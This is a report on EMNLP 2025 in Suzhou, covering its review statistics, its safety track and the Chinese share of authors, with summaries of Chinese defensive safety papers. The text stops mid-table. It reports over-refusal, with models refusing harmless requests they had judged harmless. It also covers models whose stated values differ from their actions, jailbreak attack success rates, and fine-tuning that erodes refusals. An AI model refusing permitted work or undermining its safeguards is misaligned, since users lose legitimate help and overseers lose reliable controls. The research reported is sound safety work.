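# EMNLP 2025 in Suzhou and Chinese Participation in Language Model Safety Research

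## The conference, its review process and its safety program

The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) is a yearly academic conference on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Much of the work presented there is now about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. SIGDAT, a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs the conference. The ACL publishes the accepted papers in the ACL Anthology, a free online archive of papers from its own and related conferences.

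EMNLP 2025, the 30th edition, took place in Suzhou, a city in eastern China near Shanghai, and online from 4 to 9 November. The first EMNLP was a workshop with 14 accepted papers. The general chair, Dirk Hovy, reported more than 8,000 submissions and more than 3,000 accepted papers for 2025 in his welcome to the proceedings, *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025). He thought Suzhou was a fitting place for the anniversary, partly because so much of the NLP community lives there. The proceedings are therefore a large public record to search for academic research on language model safety in China.

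### What safety papers measure

Alignment means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. In safety papers it often means, more narrowly, training the model to refuse harmful requests and still answer the rest. In safety training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text, show it examples of good answers and of refusals, and reward the responses that human or automated raters prefer.

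Safety training is one kind of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can also undo safety, so a hospital that fine-tunes a safe model on its own harmless records may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Researchers at NC State found that they could preserve a model's safety behavior by "freezing" particular neurons, leaving them unchanged while the rest of the model adapted to a new task. They also wanted to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that safety training can cause.

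A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. It can wrap a harmful request in a role-play or include a string of odd characters. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills. They often use another language model to judge whether an answer fulfills the request. Rates from papers that use different judges or test requests are hard to compare.

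A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also track over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful. The standard example is a programmer asking how to kill a process. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, call this over-rejection and try to avoid it in models that take spoken input. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, recast each query as a choice between refusing and answering, and test harmful and benign queries side by side. One mechanism they identify, "safety shift", works by raising the refusal rate, so a defense that uses it can lower the attack success rate while increasing over-refusal.

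A safety result needs at least two numbers, one for harm and one for what the model can still do. *SafeKey* (2025), a paper on models that reason before they answer, follows the usual form. It reports lowering the harmfulness rate by 9.6% while maintaining general abilities.

### From submission to acceptance

EMNLP uses ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing system that several conferences share and that ran five cycles in 2025. According to ACL's *[EMNLP 2025] First Call for Papers*, authors who hoped to present in Suzhou submitted to ARR by 19 May 2025, with up to eight pages for a long paper and four for a short one. They named a preferred conference and the co-authors who would review other papers in return. Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other. An area chair then wrote a meta-review, a summary judgment that draws on the individual reviews.

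Authors could then either commit their paper to EMNLP, with its reviews attached, by 31 July, or revise it and go through another ARR cycle. Senior area chairs made recommendations on the committed papers by subject area. The four program chairs made the final decisions and notified authors on 20 August.

A committed paper could be accepted to the Main Conference, to Findings, or to neither. Findings is the second tier, for papers that the chairs did not choose for the Main Conference but judged to be "solid work with sufficient substance, quality and novelty". Findings papers also appear in the Anthology, and their authors presented them as posters in Suzhou. The chairs chose 325 Main Conference papers for talks based on topic variety as well as high scores, so a talk does not reliably show how highly a paper ranked.

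The program chairs accepted 1,811 papers to the Main Conference and 1,417 to Findings. They give the Main Conference acceptance rate as 22.16%, which is 1,811 divided by 8,174. But senior area chairs made recommendations on only 4,512 committed papers, and 1,811 is about 40% of those.

The gap comes from papers that dropped out between the two steps. Of the 8,174 papers, 7,916 came from the May 2025 ARR cycle and 258 from earlier cycles. The May figure is far larger than the number of committed papers, so it must include submissions that were never committed. ARR asks authors for a preferred conference only to calculate acceptance rates, and those who named EMNLP were free to go elsewhere. The 8,174 also include 778 papers that authors withdrew before they had three reviews and 670 that the organizers rejected without a full review (desk rejections).

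| Out of | Main Conference | Main Conference and Findings together |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,174 counted submissions | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| The 6,726 left after early withdrawals and desk rejections | 26.9% | 48.0% |
| The 4,512 committed papers | 40.1% | 71.5% |

The Main Conference accepted about 22% of all papers submitted in May and about 40% of those committed after the July reviews. The second rate is higher because many people with poor reviews did not commit their papers. The 22% rate is better for comparison with conferences that have one round of review, where weak papers also count as submissions, and it follows the practice of other ARR conferences that year. "About 40%" is ambiguous on its own, because it could also describe the share of all submissions accepted to either the Main Conference or Findings.

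The number of Findings papers is slightly uncertain. The chairs give a total of 1,417, but their breakdown into 1,246 long and 149 short papers adds up to 1,395. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in ACL conference papers, reports 1,405 Findings papers and 1,809 Main Conference papers, based on the Anthology. Late withdrawals and the rule that a paper must be presented to appear in the proceedings could explain some of the differences. None of them changes any percentage here by more than a fraction of a percentage point.

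The review system was under strain. ARR had 13,048 reviewers and 1,989 area chairs in the May cycle, but more than half of the submitted papers were missing at least one review at the deadline. The chairs sent reminders and called in emergency reviewers until every paper had three reviews and a meta-review. They also began desk-rejecting the submissions of reviewers who had at least three assigned papers, delivered no reviews and gave no notice of an emergency or delay. Only 69 people met these criteria. *HalluCitation Matters* links the growth in submissions to lower requirements for reviewers, who often have to judge many papers on unfamiliar topics in little time. Several people in the field read each accepted paper and thought it good enough, but they did not necessarily rerun its experiments.

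### The safety track

"Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was the first of 31 subject areas in ACL's call for papers. Agents, human-AI interaction and retrieval-augmented models (which look up documents before they answer) came next, and older topics such as machine translation and parsing were much further down. The order was not alphabetical and probably reflects where the organizers expected interest, though they did not explain it in the call. The safety track had five senior area chairs, compared with twelve for agents and four for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

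The program chairs published no submission or acceptance counts for safety. The only track they reported separately was the year's special theme, on links between NLP and other disciplines. Of its 100 committed papers, 41 were accepted to the Main Conference and 32 to Findings. The Main Conference rate of 41% and the combined rate of 73% are close to the 40% and 71.5% for all committed papers, but one small track is not enough to estimate the rates for safety papers.

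A reader also cannot rebuild the safety track from the Anthology, because its entries record a paper's volume, pages and any award but not its subject area. Any count of "safety papers at EMNLP 2025" therefore depends on judgments about titles and abstracts, and two careful readers will disagree about which papers to include. For a sense of scale, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on LLM safety from the major ACL conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024, and found the work heavily centered on English.

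Where the line around safety research is drawn matters because much of it fits equally well under another heading, most clearly interpretability. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that look inside a model to find the causes of unsafe outputs and use the findings to make the model safer. In *OII researchers to explore LLM interpretability at EMNLP 2025* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute presents a paper as interpretability work, though its subject is the safety mechanisms that training leaves in a model. The agents area covers models that carry out tasks with tools, where the danger lies more in what the model does than in what it writes. In a Main Conference paper listed in TU Darmstadt's *EMNLP 2025 accepts 10 UKP papers* (2025), Fang, Zhu and Gurevych try to detect and correct an agent's misaligned actions before it takes them, so the paper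 belongs here by subject. Work on stereotypes or unfair treatment had a separate area, "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness", which many people would count as safety and many would not.

A count of the papers in the safety track alone, if the organizers released one, would therefore miss some relevant work. A keyword search of all the papers would include irrelevant ones, because "alignment" is also an old machine translation term for matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation.

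### Workshops and tutorials

EMNLP 2025 seems to have had no workshop devoted to language model safety. The Workshop on Trustworthy NLP, an obvious candidate, met in Albuquerque that year.

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on analyzing and interpreting neural networks, came closest to safety research. Its organizers wanted to know what language models learn and how to build models that are easier to understand. They also ran a competition. In one part, entrants tried to locate the circuit, the set of internal components a model uses for a given task. In the other, they tried to find where a model stores a particular variable. The smallest required tests used GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The invited speaker, Quanshi Zhang, was from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Safety work can draw on this basic research, but few of its questions mention harm.

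The date of the workshop is uncertain. BlackboxNLP (2025) announced 10 November, a day after the conference ended, when the workshop's program was still under construction. *SEM, a smaller conference on word and sentence meaning also held alongside EMNLP, ran on 8 and 9 November, according to the University of Pennsylvania (2025). The organizers may well have moved the workshop after announcing the 10 November date.

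Widening NLP, a workshop that aims to bring under-represented groups into the field, met on 8 November. Its schedule listed a morning keynote on testing language models in many languages (WiNLP, 2025). Safety came up in passing in the *Proceedings of the 9th Widening NLP Workshop*, where Li, Kang and De Bie give AI safety as a reason for comparing the moral judgments of people and language models across languages. They use real disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly.

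None of the seven tutorials on 8 November was about safety either. *Tutorial Abstracts* (Pyatkin and Vlachos, 2025) lists their topics as efficient inference, instruction tuning, spoken agents, code, new languages, neuro-symbolic methods and continual learning. The instruction tuning tutorial came closest, because it covered preference optimization and reinforcement learning, which developers also use for safety training.

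This should not be attributed to the host country, because EMNLP chose its tutorials jointly with three other ACL conferences, and a proposal on safety could easily end up at a different conference. *Guardrails and Security for LLMs* (2025) was a tutorial at the ACL's annual meeting in Vienna in July, and *Beyond Guardrails* (2025) was on the program of an Asia-Pacific conference in Mumbai in December.

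### Awards

The Best Paper Award went to *Infini-gram mini* (2025), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It describes a search engine for exact phrases in the huge text collections that developers use to train language models. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, according to the Allen School (2026), the university's computer science school. The paper has some bearing on safety testing, though safety isn't its subject. The team used the engine to search training text for benchmark questions and found questions from many widely used benchmarks. A model trained on that text can score well on those benchmarks from memory.

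Senior area chairs also gave awards within their own tracks. Leslie (2025) reported in *Siyu Liang Wins the SAC Highlight Award at EMNLP 2025!* that one of them went to a study of how the speech recognition system Whisper handles languages with little training data. Attendees voted for a separate People's Choice Award through the conference platform (Underline, *EMNLP 2025*, 2025).

The award-winning paper closest to safety was *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which received an Outstanding Paper award. The program chairs limited that category to under 2.5% of accepted papers. NYU Shanghai's *When AI Says One Thing but Does Another* puts the award at the top 0.5%, which is compatible with that limit. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* tests whether language models act on the values they state, using a dataset of 14,800 actions, each tied to a value, across 12 cultures and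 11 social topics. The models' stated values and chosen actions often differed, by amounts that varied with the model and the situation. This result concerns alignment in the broad sense, and it is a problem for any safety test that relies on asking a model what it would do. The paper does not address jailbreaks or refusals, which are the subject of much of the safety literature.

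## How large the Chinese share was, and how it is counted

There seems to be no published breakdown of EMNLP 2025 authors by country. The chairs' messages in *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* don't include one. The general chair called Suzhou "home to a large share of the NLP community" when welcoming guests, but this was not a measurement.

The best substitute is ACL 2025, the ACL's annual meeting, held in Vienna about three months earlier. It used the same reviewing system and accepted a similar number of papers. About half of its authors worked in China, so a similar share at EMNLP is a reasonable guess. If Hong Kong is counted separately, the mainland's share may have been closer to two-fifths.

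### The nearest available figures

The ACL figures come from a forum post. Joanne (2025), in *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*, gave these shares as the conference opened:

| | All authors, 2025 | First authors, 2025 | First authors, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 51.0% | 51.3% | 30.5% |
| United States | 18.6% | 14.0% | 29.5% |
| India | 2.3% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
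| Germany | 2.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |

The post doesn't make clear whether its author figures cover submitted or accepted papers. Its total of about 20,000 authors works out to 6.5 per accepted paper or 2.4 per submission. Accepted papers are therefore the better guess, unless the total counts each person only once.

Some of the jump from 2024 may come from a change in the counting, although Joanne describes it as the continuation of a trend. Submissions to ACL rose by 70% over the same period. If accepted papers grew at the same rate, the number with a first author in China nearly tripled, while the number with a first author in the US fell by about a fifth. Such a fall is hard to believe in a field growing this fast.

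Paper Copilot's *EMNLP 2024 Venue Overview* lists Amazon as the largest affiliation at the previous EMNLP, in Miami, with 340 entries, followed by Fudan University in Shanghai (292), Microsoft (270) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (226). Institution counts are hard to use for comparing countries because one institution can have researchers in several. Microsoft, for example, has a large research laboratory in Beijing.

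### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose a paper has four authors, two in China and two in the US, and the first author is in China. If a country gets full credit for every paper with at least one author there, China and the US get one paper each. If only the first author counts, China gets one and the US gets none. Under fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper, each country gets half.

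At a hypothetical conference with 100 papers, 40 have authors only in China, 40 have authors only in the US, and the other 20 are like the invented paper.

| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | 60% | 60% |
| First author | 60% | 40% |
| Fractional | 50% | 50% |

For the same set of papers, China is level with the US under two of the counting rules and 20 points ahead under the third. The shares in the first row add up to more than 100% because that rule counts joint papers twice. It measures how many of the papers had someone in China working on them. Fractional counting is better for dividing the whole conference among countries, and first authorship is a rough guide to who did most of the work.

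China's share of papers at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference held in Rio de Janeiro, depended on the counting method. The computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy counted the more than 5,000 accepted papers in three ways, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). When every institution on a paper got full credit, mainland China had about 44% of the total for the 50 largest contributors, and the US about 32%. When the institutions on each paper shared the credit, China had 28.1% and the US 28.3%.

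The counting rule may not explain all of that difference. The two countries add up to 76% in the first count and 56% in the second, which suggests that the second covered every institution, not just the top 50. A top-50 list favors countries whose research is concentrated in a few large universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing, which ranked first, had an author on 332 papers and the first author on 174 of them.

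Lopushanskyy's fractional method also divides credit by institution, not by author. If the invented paper's two Chinese authors worked at different universities and its two American authors at the same university, China would get two-thirds of the credit.

Joanne's "all authors" figure counts people, so a paper with ten authors has ten times the weight of a paper with one. At ACL 2025, 250 papers had ten authors or more. Counting this way made little difference to China's share, which was almost the same among first authors as among all authors. The US share was higher among all authors (18.6%) than among first authors (14.0%), so US authors were more common in later positions on the author list than in first place. Under the any-author rule, China's share of ACL papers must have been at least 51.3%, its first-author share, because every paper with a first author in China counts.

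Researchers who study publication patterns often apply several counting rules to the same data. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), a study of papers across the sciences, gives full credit to each country listed on a paper in its main analysis. It then checks how the results change when only the first, last or corresponding author is counted.

### Double affiliations, Hong Kong and names

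Many authors list two affiliations, such as a university and the company where they are interning. If both are in China, the country total is unaffected. If one is in Shanghai and the other in Singapore, whoever is counting has to give both countries full credit, give each half, or credit only the one listed first. Software that reads affiliations also introduces errors. Paper Copilot warns that missing or ambiguous affiliations can appear as blank or unmapped entries in its country charts.

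Including Hong Kong makes a bigger difference, because its institutions had 7.7% of the ICLR top-50 total, separate from the mainland's 44%. Together they had 51.7% of the credit that went to those 50 institutions, a total that counts joint papers more than once. This does not show that China produced more than half of all the papers at the conference, as some social media users concluded after adding the two figures.

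The ACL figure for China probably includes Hong Kong. Joanne lists authors' countries down to France, at 1.2%, and Hong Kong isn't on the list, though its universities are too active in the field to have a smaller share than France. If the ratio of Hong Kong to mainland authors was the same at ACL as in the ICLR count, mainland China had about 43% of ACL authors. This estimate is rough because the two conferences differ and the ICLR ratio covers only large institutions.

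Affiliations are a better basis for counting the Chinese share than surnames, which don't show which country's universities and companies paid for the research. A count by surname would probably have put Heng Ji, a keynote speaker in Suzhou, and Violet Peng, a program chair, under China, although they worked at the University of Illinois and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It would also miss people with European or Indian names who work in Beijing. Names such as Lee are common in several countries.

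### The share among safety papers

There seems to be no published count for the safety papers either. The overall share is a starting point for an estimate, but Chinese groups could easily be more or less active in safety than in the rest of NLP.

Someone could estimate the Chinese share by hand by drawing a random sample from the proceedings' contents list, keeping the papers whose abstracts deal with harmful outputs, jailbreaks, refusals or misaligned behavior, and reading the affiliations on each paper's first page. If the true share was about half, a sample of 100 safety papers would usually give a result within 10 percentage points of it, and a sample of 30 would usually come within 18. The smaller sample could not reliably distinguish a share of 40% from 55%. The result could also change depending on whether the count uses first authors or any author, and on which papers are considered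 to be about safety.

### Who organized the conference

Chinese institutions probably had a much smaller part in organizing the conference than in writing its papers. Of the 42 organizing committee members listed in the proceedings, three worked at Chinese universities. Two were the local chairs, Wei Ji and Jiaheng Liu, from Nanjing University's Suzhou campus. The third was Juntao Li of Soochow University, also in Suzhou, who shared responsibility for internal communications. A fourth member, the industry track chair Sebastien Montella, worked for the Chinese company Huawei, but the list doesn't give his location. Twenty members worked for American universities, companies or research institutes.

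Everyone in a senior position worked outside China. Dirk Hovy, the general chair, was at Bocconi University in Milan. The four program chairs came from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, Carnegie Mellon University and UCLA. Besides Ji, the keynote speakers were Jana Diesner of the Technical University of Munich and Hannaneh Hajishirzi of the University of Washington. SIGDAT, the group that runs EMNLP, lists its four officers in its *2025Q3 Reports* (2025); they worked in South Korea, the US and the Netherlands.

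The safety track's five senior area chairs are listed in the proceedings without affiliations. Zhuosheng Zhang is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Kai-Wei Chang, who was also SIGDAT's vice president, is at UCLA. Greg Durrett moved from the University of Texas at Austin to New York University that year. Leon Derczynski (of NVIDIA) and Ninareh Mehrabi worked for American technology companies.

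Seniority is one likely reason for the gap between authors and organizers. A student can be the first author of a paper, but conferences usually choose chairs who have been active in the community for years. If so, the organizing committee partly reflects who was writing papers a decade ago, and more of its members will probably come from China in the future.

### Why the share is so large

The conference's location is probably the least important reason for the large Chinese share. Authors submitted and committed their papers online, and those who couldn't travel to Suzhou could take part remotely, with virtual poster sessions just before and after each day's program. More importantly, authors in China made up about half of all authors at ACL 2025, which met in Austria.

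The submission figures also give little evidence of a host-country effect. EMNLP received 4,909 submissions in 2023, 6,105 in 2024 and 8,174 in 2025, according to OpenAccept's *Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP)*. Submissions grew 24% in 2024 and 34% in 2025, when the conference was held in China, but ACL's submissions grew 70% in 2025.

The location could still have had a smaller effect on the Chinese share. An author in Nanjing whose paper had already been reviewed might prefer a conference a short train ride away that didn't require a visa, and some authors abroad might avoid a trip to China. But the location probably affected who attended more than who wrote the papers. Country counts made by the same rule for several years of EMNLP would show whether the Chinese share rose in 2025 and fell back afterwards.

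The growth of Chinese AI research explains more of the large Chinese share. China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 17% in 2015 to 36% in 2025, while the US share fell from 16% to 12%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). China's rise was not steady, since its share had been almost 29% in 2010. These figures cover a much wider range of work than NLP conferences, but they show that a large Chinese share is normal across the field. The share at ACL was higher still, so factors more specific to NLP or to leading conferences may also contribute.

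The way Chinese institutions reward publication may help explain the size of the Chinese share. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, grades conferences A, B or C, and many Chinese computer science departments use the grades when they judge students and staff. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's web page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* lists the federation's recommended conferences in software engineering and AI by grade, with their submission deadlines for 2026.

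EMNLP has a B in both the 2022 and 2026 editions of the CCF list, and OpenAccept's *Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL)* shows an A for ACL in both. An author in China who cares about the grade therefore has a reason to try ACL first. But EMNLP is in the top class alongside ACL in a similar list, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence's *中国人工智能学会推荐国际学术会议*.

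A dispute over NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, showed how Chinese organizations can use these rewards. In March 2026 its organizers said they could not accept submissions from institutions under US sanctions. In response, the China Association for Science and Technology, a national body for scientists, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend that year's conference. It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative works in applications for its projects, Yicai Global (2026) reported. The CCF urged its members not to submit papers, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The Transmitter reported that the organizers clarified their policy on 27 March, the day of the association's announcement.

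These organizations evidently expected funding and recognition to influence where researchers publish, so such rewards plausibly add to the number of Chinese papers at EMNLP, though the dispute doesn't show by how much. They explain the growth in that number less well, because EMNLP's CCF grade did not change between 2022 and 2026. A fixed reward can still produce more papers when more researchers compete for it, so the growth of Chinese NLP remains the stronger explanation.

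## How safety papers from Chinese groups work

Chinese groups at EMNLP 2025 worked on cleaning fine-tuning data, training models to reason about safety, protecting models that accept images, and testing whether models hold stable values. They also published new jailbreak attacks. The five papers below are examples of the defensive and testing work, not a representative sample.

All five papers rely mainly on small models from 2023 and 2024 that anyone can download, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The four defense papers need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as GPT-4o. A university can also retrain a model of this size on a few graphics processors (GPUs). The results are mostly untested on the strongest models.

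### Filtering fine-tuning data

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims to find the harmless examples that weaken a model's refusals during fine-tuning, so that developers can remove them beforehand. This Main Conference paper came from researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Beihang University, Wuhan University and Peking University.

The most damaging examples tended to have long answers, often written as lists. In Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, about 276 of every 1,000 answers are list-style. Of the 1,000 examples the method rated riskiest for Meta's Llama 3.1, 872 had list-style answers, and the answers were about two and a half times as long as average. Li and colleagues suggest that models normally refuse harmful requests briefly, and that training on long, point-by-point answers disrupts this pattern. An ordinary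 content filter can't catch such examples because their content is harmless.

Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers that each of its layers computes as it processes text. It has four steps:

1. Find the layer that most affects refusals. The researchers strengthened and weakened the layers one at a time, by 10% and 20%, and counted how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding instructions the model refused. In Llama 3.1 the 13th layer mattered most.
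2. Take 100 harmful instructions and pair each with a refusal and with a harmful answer. Average the activations at that layer for the refusals, and separately for the harmful answers.
3. Score each fine-tuning example by its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores.

The scores identify risky data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5%, and fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%. The 0% result is less impressive than it looks, because the lowest-scoring answers were very short and the model may have learned only to write little. The researchers also didn't test it for over-refusal.

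The gain from removing risky data was much smaller. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and mathematics, and removed either 2,000 at random or the 2,000 with the highest scores. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received the most harmful kind of answer after fine-tuning, first with random removal and then with removal by score.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
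|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 → 22 | 14.5 → 10.25 | 37.5 → 31.5 |
| Medical questions | 29.25 → 28.75 | 11 → 10.25 | 25.75 → 20.5 |
| Mathematics | 18.75 → 18 | 14.5 → 14.5 | 26.25 → 25.5 |

The average improvement is 2.7 percentage points, and five of the nine improvements are below one point. The test has 400 requests, so an improvement of 0.75 points is three requests, which could easily be chance. Results on larger models were just as uneven. The filter lowered the rate by 6 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but by less than a point for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

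Models fine-tuned on data filtered by Li and colleagues' method did about as well at their tasks as models fine-tuned after examples were removed at random. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU, while three rival methods took between three and six hours. Removing the longest answers would take even less compute, but Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with that, so it isn't clear how much using the activations helps. They say that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

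### Reasoning about safety before answering

*Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge the safety of each step of its reasoning as it writes. The Main Conference version lists Beihang University, the search company Baidu and Zhongguancun Laboratory as affiliations. The results here are from the February 2025 preprint.

They started with a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It answered about 52,000 ordinary instructions and 520 harmful ones, and labeled each step as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. A separate safety classifier then refined the labels. The researchers fine-tuned six smaller models to reproduce the reasoning, the labels and the answers. They also added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

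$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log P(\text{correct label}) - \log P(\text{opposite label})\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives the correct label's probability as a share of the two labels' combined probability. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the opposite label 0.15, the share is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.22. If the two probabilities are equal, the loss is about 0.69. Training therefore raises the correct label's probability relative to the opposite label's. When the trained model is in use, the system hides unsafe reasoning from the user.

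Across the six models and three kinds of attack, the defense cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 5%. The best of the five rival defenses, which uses an external classifier to check prompts, cut it to 22%. The defense did worst against one of the attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, an older open model, where the success rate was 37%, compared with 23% for the external classifier.

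None of the five competing methods retrains the model, so the large gap could come from the extra safety training rather than the reasoning. A version trained on plain refusals of the same 520 harmful instructions would have helped separate the two. When the researchers left out the labels, attack success rates rose by 20 to 45 points on Vicuna but changed little on Llama 3 for two of the three attacks.

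The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Zhu and colleagues used XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests with alarming words. The Qwen and Mistral models answered about as many of these as before, but the Llama and Vicuna models refused more often, so the preprint's conclusion that the method "does not lead to over-refusals" is too strong.

In one failure, a user asked how to "strangle options", which is a real trading strategy. The model defined the strategy incorrectly in its reasoning, raised the possibility of insider trading and refused. In another case, the model gave a harmful answer with no reasoning and labeled it safe. Because the model writes the labels itself, they don't help when it misjudges the request.

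Zhu and colleagues left two extensions to future work: reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, and models that accept images as input. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025), a preprint from the month before the conference, combines the two.

A later paper, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), compares reasoning models with matched models that lack reasoning training, on six measures that include safety, bias and privacy. The reasoning models were often better at multi-step problems but worse on at least one of the six measures. These results suggest that reasoning training can make a model less safe when it doesn't focus on safety. They don't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who trained on reasoning about safety in particular.

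### Models that take images

A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model. Refusals that the language model learned from text may fail when part of a harmful request is in a picture.

*SURE* (Gou, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a Main Conference paper from Hefei University of Technology and Tsinghua University, first tested a prompt that told models to reason about safety before answering. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model, the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 59% to 6% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 21%. In some cases the model correctly concluded that a request was harmless, then apologized and refused anyway.

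They then fine-tuned the models to reason this way. The training data contained 538 harmful instructions written inside images, 50 harmless requests that sound harmful and 570 ordinary questions about images. GPT-4o generated the reasoning. For a harmful request, the reasoning identified the user's intent and the rule that the request broke, and a refusal followed. For a harmless request that sounded harmful, the reasoning explained why it was harmless and compared it with a harmful one of the same form, and an answer followed. Each example appeared in training both with and without the reasoning, so that the models could still give short answers.

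The table compares SURE with other defenses on LLaVA-1.5. The first column averages the rates over four sets of attacks, and MM-Vet tests general ability.

| Defense | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered, of 200 | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 200 | 33.3 |
| AdaShield (a safety prompt) | 15% | 151 | 30.0 |
| ECSO (checks the output) | 28% | 200 | 29.6 |
| ETA (checks input and output) | 14% | 189 | 32.6 |
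| VLGuard (safety fine-tuning) | 7% | 45 | 27.0 |
| SPA-VL (preference training) | 8% | 198 | 23.4 |
| SURE | 3% | 198 | 32.5 |

The paper's captions label the harmless requests in its tables as "rejected", but the numbers must count requests that were answered, because the tables mark higher numbers as better and the undefended model rarely refuses.

VLGuard has the second-lowest attack success rate in the table, but the model refused more than three-quarters of the harmless requests. SURE did well on all three measures, but it lowered LLaVA's score on a set of science questions with images from 68 to 64.

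The over-refusal test was probably too easy, because its 200 requests come from XSTest, as do the 50 harmless requests used in training. On a different set of harmless images and questions, LLaVA's refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 5%. The trained model also refused only 59% of harmful requests that came with harmful images, so the near-zero attack success rates don't hold for every kind of input.

SURE helped LLaVA least when the image and text were harmless separately but harmful together, raising its score on a test of such cases only from 30.5 to 31.1. In *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide*, Cai, Liu and colleagues train models to reason about this problem. *DailySafe* (2026) extends safety testing to everyday multi-turn conversations with images.

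Gou and colleagues also trained models on the final answers alone, without the reasoning, a comparison close to the one missing from *Reasoning-to-Defend*. After this training, one of the models, DeepSeek-VL, was better at resisting simple attacks but worse at resisting more complex ones. At least for that model, training on the reasoning provided a benefit that training on refusals alone did not.

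#### Direct preference optimization and its adversarial version

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model good answers to copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In safety training the preferred answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y_p \mid x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

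Here x is the request, y_p the preferred answer and y_r the rejected one. The model in training is f_θ, and f_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of f_θ from before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. A higher value of the constant β keeps the model closer to the reference.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β set to 1, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss has the same form as the one for labels in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, but it compares whole answers and measures them against a reference.

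This kind of training uses only ordinary images. An attacker who can read the model's weights can search for small changes to an image that make a harmful answer likely. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) add adversarial training, or training on the worst inputs a search can find. The team worked at ShanghaiTech University, Sun Yat-sen University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Tsinghua University, and the results here are from their February 2025 preprint.

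They change DPO in two places. Before each update, a search finds the small image change δ* that makes the rejected answer most likely. The model in training then sees the changed image, while the reference sees the original. They also replace the usual reference with f_AT, a model that has already learned to give safe answers to images changed in this way:

$$L_{\text{ADPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y_p \mid x + \delta^*)}{f_{\text{AT}}(y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(y_r \mid x + \delta^*)}{f_{\text{AT}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

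The training data consisted of 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's results on the attack that worked best against the original model and on two tests of general ability.

| Training | Attack success | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
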